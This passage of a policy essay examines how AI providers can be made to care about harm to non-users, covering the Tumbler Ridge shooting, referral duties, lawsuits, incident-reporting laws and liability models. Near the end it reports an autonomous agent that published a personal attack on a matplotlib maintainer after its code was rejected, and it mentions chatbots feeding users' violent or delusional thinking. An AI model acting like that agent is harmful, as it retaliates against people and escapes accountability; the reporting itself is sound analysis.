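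Some of this work had begun months before the letter. But loosening the rule for new cases does not mean that old ones get reviewed. In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the killings. Police would have had eight months to make inquiries and could have checked her alleged access to firearms, but they might also have spoken to her once and taken no further action.

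### Lawsuits and proposed laws

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. DW reported that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By Sharma's count, families and survivors filed seven lawsuits in federal court in California in April 2026 and another 30 on 2 September. British Columbia and the local school board filed a 38th on 21 September, seeking money for policing, health care, a replacement school and other public costs. Their claims against OpenAI include failure to warn the police, defective design, and supplying ChatGPT again to someone it had already banned for violent misuse.

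Early on, OpenAI asked a U.S. court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge victims' lawsuits, arguing that British Columbia's courts were better placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health care and firearms (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a separate case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it has argued in a motion that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

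The litigation has already forced some disclosure. When announcing the lawsuit, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December, US federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of it unsealed, except for discussions of weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited provincial privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Even where the act applies, it lets a company disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious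 injury.

A provider can also be sued for reviewing users' conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who say OpenAI let outside contractors review conversations without consent. A company that reads more chats to find dangerous users therefore takes on a different legal risk. Clear rules on review and referral would help with both risks.

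Canadian politicians began to discuss such rules within two weeks of the shooting. Ministers left a meeting with OpenAI disappointed, and the justice minister threatened legislation (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged the government to bring chatbots under the law on harmful online content that it was then revising.

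The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June. According to its title in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the bill would enact a Digital Safety Act and set up a commission. It would also give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly" and require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, an advocate quoted in that article, thought the bill's effect would depend on details still to come. A crisis protocol might require a call to the police, or only a helpline number on the screen.

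British Columbia welcomed the bill but had wanted more (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Its attorney general has also proposed changes to the Criminal Code. In late September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but The Canadian Press could not establish whether he meant the existing bill or a new one (*Parliament to address AI safety*, 2026).

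### Should a provider have to warn?

The province bases its main claim on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 ruling by the California Supreme Court. A patient had told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. According to Sharma, no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

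Supporters of such a duty can argue that the provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. A person planning an attack may hide it from family and teachers but describe it to a chatbot. OpenAI already had people deciding whether to call the police, so a legal duty would have set a standard for that decision without requiring a new kind of surveillance. Without a legal standard, each company sets its own threshold for reporting and can change it in private. An unnecessary inquiry is also usually less serious than a death that a report might have prevented.

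Many unnecessary inquiries would make that comparison less favourable. A therapist knows the patient, can ask questions, and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write fiction, vent anger or describe intrusive thoughts that frighten them. OpenAI has said that a police visit can itself be distressing, and it can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. In countries where the police pursue dissidents, a duty to report threats could give the police another source of names.

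People might also stop confiding in the service. *Doing Their Duty*, a 2014 article by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared American states with and without a mandatory duty for therapists to warn about dangerous patients, and estimated that the duty increased homicides by about 5 per cent. One possible reason is that dangerous patients avoid treatment or say less in it. This is a single statistical study, and it concerns therapists rather than chatbots. Therapy can make a patient less dangerous, whereas ChatGPT allegedly reassured the Tumbler Ridge attacker that her fantasies were common. If a chatbot does nothing to reduce the danger, less is lost when such a user stops confiding in it, although the provider also loses the chance to notice the danger.

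A duty to warn the victim rather than the police would have done little in this case. Johnson reports that the targets in the complaints include a shopping centre in Edmonton and a high-rise in Calgary, both in another province. Warning their managers would not have protected a school in Tumbler Ridge.

Police also have limited time, so they may reach fewer dangerous users when a provider sends more referrals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 users a year are planning an attack and police can properly investigate 200 referrals. Under a strict rule, the provider sends 200 referrals, 50 of them about real plans, and police investigate them all. Under a looser rule, it sends 4,000, of which 90 are about real plans. If police can still investigate only 200 and can't tell which are most urgent, they will reach four or five of the dangerous users on average, instead of 50. Good ranking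 of the referrals or more police staff would change this result.

All this favours a narrow duty over a broad one. The duty could require a provider to refer a user to the police if the user states an intention to kill and appears to have the means, once a trained person has read the conversation in context. The provider could offer less alarming help, such as contact with a crisis service, to someone who describes violent thoughts but shows no sign of a plan. OpenAI has voluntarily adopted somewhat broader criteria for referral than these, and it could publish how many referrals it makes and how many the police find useful.

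### What providers must report to regulators

Laws on reporting AI incidents are instead meant to inform a public body about failures of AI systems, and most apply only after serious harm has occurred. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the European Union's AI Act. The EU has also published a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to meet their duties under the act.

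| Rules | What requires a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours |
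| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

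Even if all these rules had been in force and covered Canada, none would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because nobody had yet died and the model had not escaped anyone's control. California's 24-hour deadline applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, so it would not have covered a threatened shooting. Even the attack would probably not have qualified, because a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from particular dangers such as expert help with a biological weapon. The European definition might have covered the deaths if regulators accepted that the system had contributed to them, but a report at that point could only have helped prevent later harm.

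California's clause on deception is unusual because it can require a report before anyone is hurt. An earlier version of New York's act used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but New York replaced this with California's definition, including the clause on deception. The European definition leaves out near misses, though other companies might learn of a danger from them in time to fix it.

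The public has no official count of the incidents companies have reported in California. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state does not have to start producing anonymised annual summaries until January 2027. The EU does not require authorities to publish individual reports either. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but another provider can then learn from a report only if the regulator passes on the lesson.

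Public databases are more open and have less authority. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which accepts alleged harms and near misses. Its entry on Tumbler Ridge includes a copy of O'Leary's letter. Researchers and journalists can use such entries to find repeated failures, but the database cannot compel a company to supply chat logs or change a product. Most of its contents have already appeared in the press. It hosts several classification schemes, but according to Sidhu and colleagues nobody has applied any of them to every case, which makes trends hard to measure.

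### Connecting use with harm

A provider sees what people type, while hospitals, banks, police and victims see what happens afterwards. Stein and colleagues argue that governments should connect these kinds of information by collecting data on where companies have built AI into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. Governments could then use the data to choose safeguards. Stein and colleagues compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which connects doctors' observations of individual patients with a drug's effects across the population, and can then change the drug's warning label or withdraw it.

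The second ChatGPT account shows how weakly a provider's records are now connected to the evidence police hold. OpenAI had the attacker's conversations but found the account only when the attacker's name became public. Most fraud victims never learn the name of the person who defrauded them, so a provider couldn't find the scammer's account the same way. A bank might record the payment and a provider might hold the scammer's drafts without either knowing that the two records belong to the same crime.

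Connecting the records would let researchers estimate some of the unknown quantities in the formula for the spillover benefit. If police gave a provider the details of 1,000 confirmed frauds, for example, the provider could count how many involved its service to estimate the share of harm that passes through it. It could then count how many of those its monitors had flagged to estimate the rate of detection. Someone would have to match accounts to suspects without exposing other people's conversations, which is difficult when fraudsters use false names.

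Stein and colleagues discuss several other obstacles. Companies may do the work badly if they pay for it themselves, and independent researchers need both money and access. A provider may not be able to see how a customer uses its model inside another product. Stein and colleagues prefer that governments start with a few specific requests and learn which data are useful. They cite evidence that incident reporting in health care works best when hospitals connect it to standard corrective actions.

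Automated monitoring also needs information from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. These incidents were failures in running the services, so the figure may not apply to misuse. But harm to strangers should be harder for a provider to detect than its own technical faults. A simple way for non-users to report harm would help if someone reads the reports.

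### What banks' reports have achieved

Banks have had to report suspicious transactions for decades, and they do not face several of the obstacles that slow reporting about AI. Each country has a central agency to receive the reports, American banks use a common form, and American law protects them from being sued by customers over a report. Their record is therefore a useful test of whether removing those obstacles is enough to produce good results.

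American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, according to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Far fewer seem to lead to an investigation. In a 2018 survey of 19 institutions by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4 per cent of its reports. The share that police use may be higher, because banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful and police may use a report without contacting the bank that sent it.

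In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol estimated that the whole system of controls stops less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances. Pol compared the roughly $3 billion that authorities recover each year with roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, and calculated that compliance cost more than 100 times the amount recovered.

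The larger of those two amounts is very uncertain because criminals do not declare their income, but it would have to be a hundred times smaller, at about $30 billion a year, for the recovered share to reach 10 per cent. A more serious objection is that seized money is only one measure of success. Controls may also deter some crimes, make laundering more expensive, or supply evidence that convicts someone whose money has disappeared, and Pol's ratio measures none of these effects. Two years earlier, the social scientists Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had argued that hardly anyone had evaluated the controls by whether they achieved their goals. Pol's figure is therefore good evidence that authorities seize very little, but weaker evidence that the reports do no good.

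The economist Előd Takáts explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how extra reports can make things worse. A bank that fears punishment for missing a criminal will report customers it barely suspects, and the agency receiving the reports then has more trouble finding the ones that matter. AI providers could behave the same way after Tumbler Ridge, especially if a law punished them for every missed attacker but not for needless referrals. Suspicious material can also build up faster at an AI service than at a bank, since one user may write hundreds of alarming messages in a night.

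A bank usually reports an unusual pattern of payments and leaves investigators to work out whether a crime lies behind it, whereas an AI provider may have a person's own statement that they intend to kill someone. A prompt police visit could then save a life, even if hundreds of other referrals lead nowhere. Banks' experience applies more directly to fraud and other common misuse, where a provider might send thousands of weak suspicions. To improve those referrals, the provider would need the police to tell it which ones were useful, and most banks rarely get that information.

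## What makes a provider care about harm to people who are not its customers?

Banks keep sending reports that the police may never use, because the law punishes banks that stop. AI providers face much less pressure to protect people who are not their customers. When OpenAI or Anthropic closes a scammer's account, it usually acts under its own rules, and it can decide how much to spend on enforcing them.

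### Why a provider left alone spends too little

A provider bears the cost of preventing scams, but most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. It has to pay engineers and reviewers, and it loses honest customers when it bans them by mistake. Scam targets can't press for more safety as customers can, by asking for a better product or taking their business elsewhere, and they probably don't know which service the scammer uses.

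A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the provider spends x on protecting outsiders, and the chance of harm is e^(−x), so that each extra unit of spending cuts the chance by about 63 per cent. The harm, if it happens, costs 100. The provider bears a share s of that cost through damages, fines or lost business, and outsiders bear the rest. A provider that cares only about money then picks the x that minimises

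x + 100·s·e^(−x).

The provider keeps spending on safety until one more unit would reduce its expected loss by less than one unit. If x is its spending, e^(−x) is the chance of harm, and 100s is its loss when harm occurs, it stops at the point where 100·s·e^(−x) = 1, so the chance of harm is 1/(100s).

| Share of the harm the provider bears (s) | Safety spending (x) | Chance of harm | Provider's expected bill for harm | Expected loss to outsiders |
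|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.0 | 5% | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 99 |

A provider that bears a tenth of the harm spends 2.3 less on safety than one that bears all of it, and total expected harm rises from 1 to 10. Small increases in s do the most good when s is low. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 prevents 5 units of expected harm, whereas raising it from 0.5 to 1 prevents only 1. The provider's own expected bill is the same in every row, because a careless provider pays a smaller share of the harm but pays more often. At least in this model, we can't infer how safe a provider is from its record of paying little in damages.

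The model leaves out harm larger than the company could pay for. If an accident would cost 10,000 and the company has only 100, it can lose at most 100, so it will accept a 1 per cent chance of the accident. If it had to bear the full cost, it would cut the chance to 0.01 per cent. This gap is widest for the disasters that worried Critch, because there might be no court left to sue in afterwards.

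Companies also have reasons to protect strangers that the formula leaves out. Their staff may care about the victims, and a classifier bought to protect customers may protect other people too. The formula also omits the burden that false positives place on innocent users, which a provider might ignore if it had to pay only for the harm it missed.

### Lawsuits by people who never used the service

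Civil liability raises s by making the provider compensate victims. A lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams tests whether that liability covers harm to non-users. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in December 2025. According to Courthouse News, the bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking" and built it into a universe of conspiracies and attempts on his life. The claim rests on what ChatGPT told her son, so it does not depend on whether Adams used the service herself.

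The early rulings have been about procedure. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California grouped the bank's suit with 11 others, over the bank's objection, and paused all 12 until a trial judge took charge of them. The pause also stopped further argument over whether the complaints stated a valid legal claim. Courts often first decide at that stage whether a company owed the victim a duty. The lawyers who had asked for the grouping described their own cases as being about consumers injured or killed through using ChatGPT, and a ruling in favour of those users would not necessarily help somebody like Adams.

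Soelberg's estate has a separate suit in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause it because of the state case, and he refused on 13 April. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the state case centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing of Adams, and the federal one on whether it contributed to her son's suicide. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg found the allegations different enough for both suits to continue. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Adams or her son.

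Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge, Harold Kahn, ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until 6 May and to give his chat logs to lawyers for his former girlfriend. She had argued that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account when it learned of the problem, a day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring his access. The order was temporary and did not settle whether providers have a general duty to non-users. But it shows that a non-user who knows the source of a danger can ask a court to act before the harm occurs, in cases where compensation afterwards would be of little use.

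OpenAI denies that it has any general duty of this kind. On 7 December it asked federal courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says OpenAI also stated that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers support OpenAI's claim that its safeguards often worked on individual messages. They could also help the families, who can ask why so many refusals to one person led only to a ban.

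Plaintiffs face several other obstacles. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to disputes over whether a chatbot is a product or a service and over what caused a person to act. If the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech protects a chatbot's output, most negligence claims would probably fail. The commentary argues that it does, but in an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway was not prepared to say so at that stage. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, the widow of a non-user who died in the Florida State University shooting has already had to answer this defence.

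Even if courts recognise a duty, liability will work much better for some victims than for others. The families in Tumbler Ridge know who attacked them and which service she used. Someone who lost $3,000 to a romance scam may never learn that a chatbot wrote the messages. If half of such victims find out, a fifth of those sue, half of those win, and courts make the provider pay 40 per cent of the loss, the provider bears 2 per cent of the harm. In the model, it then accepts a 50 per cent chance that the harm will happen. Group lawsuits would help, but somebody would still have to connect the victims with the service.

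Liability could also discourage monitoring. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father who blames the Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide says that Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. He could not cite that figure if Google had not monitored the account. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, warns that an overly broad duty might lead companies to avoid monitoring altogether so that they could say they did not know. She expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance. To do so, they could ask what a reasonably careful provider would have noticed, but they would then have to decide how much reading of private conversations is reasonable.

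Lior favours a narrow duty that applies to conversations the provider's systems have already flagged. She argues that it may be easier to impose on a chatbot company than on a therapist, because the company promises less confidentiality. It would also let courts examine how people at the company responded to a warning without first deciding whether the chatbot was a defective product. But even therapists find violence difficult to predict, and their legal duties vary across American states. By Lior's count, 29 states require therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit but do not require it, and four recognise no such duty. A narrow duty would not cover victims whose attackers the monitoring missed, so it would do little to make a provider improve its detection.

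### Fines and orders from a regulator

A regulator can act on behalf of people who do not know they are in danger. It can also act before anyone gets hurt, because it can punish a company for breaking a rule without proving that the breach injured a particular person.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers of this kind over providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and access to a model to evaluate it. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or refusing to cooperate. Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include risks to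 public health and safety.

A fine can be much smaller than the harm and still change a company's behaviour. The provider in the earlier example, which bears a tenth of the harm, spends 2.3 on safety and has a total cost of 3.3, including its expected share of the harm. If a regulator requires it to spend 4.6, its total cost rises to 4.7, so breaking the rule saves it 1.4. If the regulator catches one breach in five, a fine of just over 7 removes that saving, even though the harm would cost 100. If it catches only one in 50, the fine has to exceed 70, so the regulator's ability to see what companies do matters as much as the maximum fine.

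Regulation has a limited ability to make a provider care about harm to people who are not its customers. A company can easily show that it has a team reviewing flagged accounts, but the regulator also needs to know whether the team catches dangerous users. A rule that counts staff or documents may increase spending without reducing harm. Companies may also gain too much influence over the people who write the rules. And since fines go to the government, a victim may still have to sue for compensation.

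People outside Europe could also benefit. If the Commission makes a provider fix a model that it runs centrally, the company may find it easier to fix the model everywhere than to maintain a separate European version. It might instead withdraw the model from Europe, in which case Europeans could still be harmed by people using it elsewhere.

In the United States, much of the public enforcement so far has come from individual states. California has sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents in July 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes coordinated suits that eight other states, including Arizona and West Virginia, brought against the company on 14 October. Many of the claims resemble those that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media, so they seem to concern users more than outsiders. State lawyers could bring similar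 suits on behalf of many people who each lost too little to hire a lawyer.

### What auditors and insurers can add

Courts, regulators and customers need to know how careful a provider is, and most of what they know comes from the provider. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check the safety and security claims of companies whose AI systems are no more than a year behind the best. The auditors would see confidential information and judge the company's practices against outside standards. They would look for misuse, unintended behaviour that harms users or third parties, poor information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

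An audit of this kind could have tested OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return, which missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. An auditor could open test accounts, get them banned, and count how often it could return with new ones. The result would be useful to people in the town even if none of them had used ChatGPT, as long as someone made the company act on a bad result.

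Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier companies, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, which involves more confidential access and an examination of the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet, so a determined company could probably still hide a serious problem from its auditor.

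Audits also go out of date, because a provider can change a model or its classifiers soon after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to lapse once the conditions behind it change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic checks and a new review after a major release or serious incident.

An auditor who depends on the company's fees also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between audit jobs and the industry, and creating a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures, such as METR and the AI Underwriting Company, and those organisations might gain business from the proposal. That is a reason to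 examine how well audits work, but it doesn't refute the case for independent checks.

An audit lets other people attach consequences to a provider's conduct, but it does not by itself make the provider bear more of the harm. An insurer is well placed to attach those consequences. Suppose the law makes a provider liable for the full harm of an accident, which is 100. An insurer that can see the provider's precautions might charge a premium of 10 if the provider spends 2.3 on safety and 1 if it spends 4.6. The provider then has a reason to spend more this year, even if its current managers expect to leave before an accident happens.

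Insurance can make a provider less careful if the insurer cannot see its precautions. In the model, a provider that pays the same premium however careful it is gains nothing from safety spending, so it spends nothing on safety. Insurers in other fields limit this problem by inspecting customers and making them pay part of each loss. They also cap their payouts, so insurance can protect victims when the harm is somewhat larger than the provider's own assets, but not in an unlimited catastrophe.

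Insurance cannot replace liability, because if a provider is not liable for harm to strangers, an insurer has no reason to charge it for endangering them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI from their policies, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for AI-related risks. The value of that cover to third parties would depend on whether it included claims by people who had never used the service.

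### Customers, investors and bad publicity

Governments are also customers, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments make audits a condition of buying AI, especially for health and defence. A hospital or bank could do the same, since it has a reputation to protect and may not want to share a supplier with a fraud network. Investors have a less direct interest, because fines, lawsuits and lost contracts reduce the value of their shares.

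However, customers' preferences may put outsiders at greater risk. A business may choose a provider because it keeps no records of conversations or seldom interrupts its users. Investors may prefer fast growth to a safeguard that blocks some paying customers. Concern for reputation can also lead a company to keep quiet. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 complaints in September accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety.

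Workplace safety provides good evidence of what publicity can do, although it is a very different setting from AI services. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that cut-off to measure how the publicity affected other employers.

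A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. Johnson looked at other workplaces nearby in the same industry, and compared the violations inspectors later found around the first kind of workplace with those they found around the second. If publicity was the only important difference between the two groups, it should explain any gap in violations. OSHA had not announced the new policy, so employers and inspectors were less likely to have adjusted penalties to avoid the cut-off. However, researchers can count violations only where inspectors go, and a press release might change where they go, a problem Johnson analyses formally in an appendix.

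A press release led to 73 per cent fewer violations at similar workplaces within 5 kilometres, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. The effect was smaller further away but persisted up to 50 kilometres. Johnson estimated that employers across that area improved about three-quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each of them. The agency would have needed another 210 inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Injuries also fell, so the improvement was not limited to paperwork.

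This is a spillover because publicity about one employer protected people who worked for another. AI services share some of the features that made the spillover possible. Regulators cannot check everything that providers do, companies watch what happens to their rivals, and the press covers their failures. A provider that sees a competitor punished for letting banned users return may well test its own system for the same problem.

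But OSHA's publicity protected employees, who could put pressure on their employer. Johnson found much larger effects where unions were stronger, and the evidence suggested that employers improved safety to avoid costly reactions from workers. Potential scam victims have no union and cannot withhold work from an AI provider. The provider's engineers have some of that power and might use it on outsiders' behalf, but they do not face the danger themselves.

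OSHA also had clear rules, inspectors who checked compliance, and a policy of publicising serious violations. AI companies mostly publish reports about misuse by their users, and they choose which cases to include. A report that a provider caught a scammer may warn other scammers, but it puts little pressure on other providers. A closer equivalent to OSHA's publicity would be a regulator's announcement that a named provider had ignored thousands of its own flags. Even that might affect a leading provider less than a first appearance in the local newspaper affects a small factory, because there are only a few leading providers and they already get a great deal of press attention.

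### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

Many people use AI models through another company's product. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist company adapts it for banking, dating or medical advice. A government might prefer to regulate the specialist, whose product poses a more specific risk. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows mathematically that regulating only the specialist can lower the safety of the finished product.

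In the simplest version of the model, the developer moves first and raises safety from zero to b₀, at a cost of b₀². The specialist then raises it to b₁, at a cost of (b₁ − b₀)². Customers pay b₁ for the product, so a safer product earns more, and the companies divide the revenue in agreed shares. If they split it equally and there is no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, bringing it to 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

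Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can then do no safety work and leave it all to the specialist. The developer's profit rises because it keeps its full half of the revenue, 0.245. The specialist must spend about 0.240 to comply, which leaves it a profit of 0.005, still better than abandoning the product. The rule has reduced safety from 0.5 to 0.49 and eliminated nearly all the specialist's profit. The developer gains less than a third of what the specialist loses, because costs rise steeply when one company does all the work.

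With these numbers, a legal safety minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by investing as before. If the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, the developer stops investing, and safety drops by as much as a quarter, to the legal minimum. Above 0.5, the rule makes the product safer, until it becomes so strict that the companies abandon the product.

The result holds only if the rule binds the specialist alone and requires less safety than the companies would have reached anyway. The developer must also have been contributing to safety, and the two companies must share the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that under these conditions, and with costs of the form used here, some weak rule always backfires. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. They also found the effect in computer simulations in which companies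 chose performance as well as safety. They do not test these theoretical results on real companies.

Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, the safety level doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would not achieve this, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised. A legal requirement lets the developer rely on that promise. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

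The model assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product, so it fits harm to customers better than harm to outsiders. If buyers pay nothing extra for the safety of strangers, the companies in the simple version of the model would not invest in it without a rule, so no rule could reduce that investment. But if lawsuits or bad publicity have given the developer a reason to protect strangers, a weak rule that places the whole burden on specialists could remove that reason, particularly if courts treat the specialist's compliance as a defence for the developer as well.

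The loss could be greater than in the model, because a developer that serves many businesses can see patterns that no single business can. If it cut its own monitoring and left each business to watch its own product, a fraud spread across several of them would be harder to detect. Sometimes the specialist itself commits the fraud, as did the Chinese studio that used Claude to run its fake dating apps. The studio had no interest in protecting the apps' users, and a rule that bound only app makers would have relied on it to report itself.

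## What changes when AI agents act for the users?

An AI developer can recognise a fraud spread across many businesses only if they all use its models. In February 2026, someone was running an AI agent called MJ Rathbun on models from several providers and switching between them, so no provider saw everything it did. After a volunteer rejected its code, the agent wrote an attack on the volunteer and published it online. For days, the volunteer could not find out who was running the agent.

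In the Poipet fraud, ChatGPT drafted messages and people sent them. When an agent sends messages itself, outsiders deal with it directly. They see what it did but often can't tell whose it is, or even that it is an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not tell users or third parties by default that they are AI.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

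Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts in Python. People download it about 130 million times a month, according to a post by Shambaugh quoted in jmason.ie (2026). The volunteers who run the project had been receiving a surge of poor AI-written code, so they required every new contribution to involve a person who understood the changes.

Willison (2026) recounts that an account named crabby-rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement through GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Shambaugh closed the request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post that named him and accused him of prejudice. According to 404 Media, it also accused him of "gatekeeping".

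The agent's post left out reasons for the rejection. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had reserved the task for beginners and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to accept from anyone. Even so, about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

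The news site Ars Technica then published quotations from Shambaugh that an AI system had invented. Readers complained, the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working because, unlike with the agent, everyone knew whom to blame.

Shambaugh asked the public for help. A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub's public records. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which suggested a program running unattended but did not show who was responsible for it. Shambaugh also asked people who used OpenClaw, the software behind the agent, to check whether it was theirs. They could reply anonymously if they proved ownership by posting a code on one of the agent's accounts.

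The operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement Shambaugh published, they called the project a "social experiment" and said the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had told it to blog often and to answer comments without asking them first. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The agent's configuration file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole.

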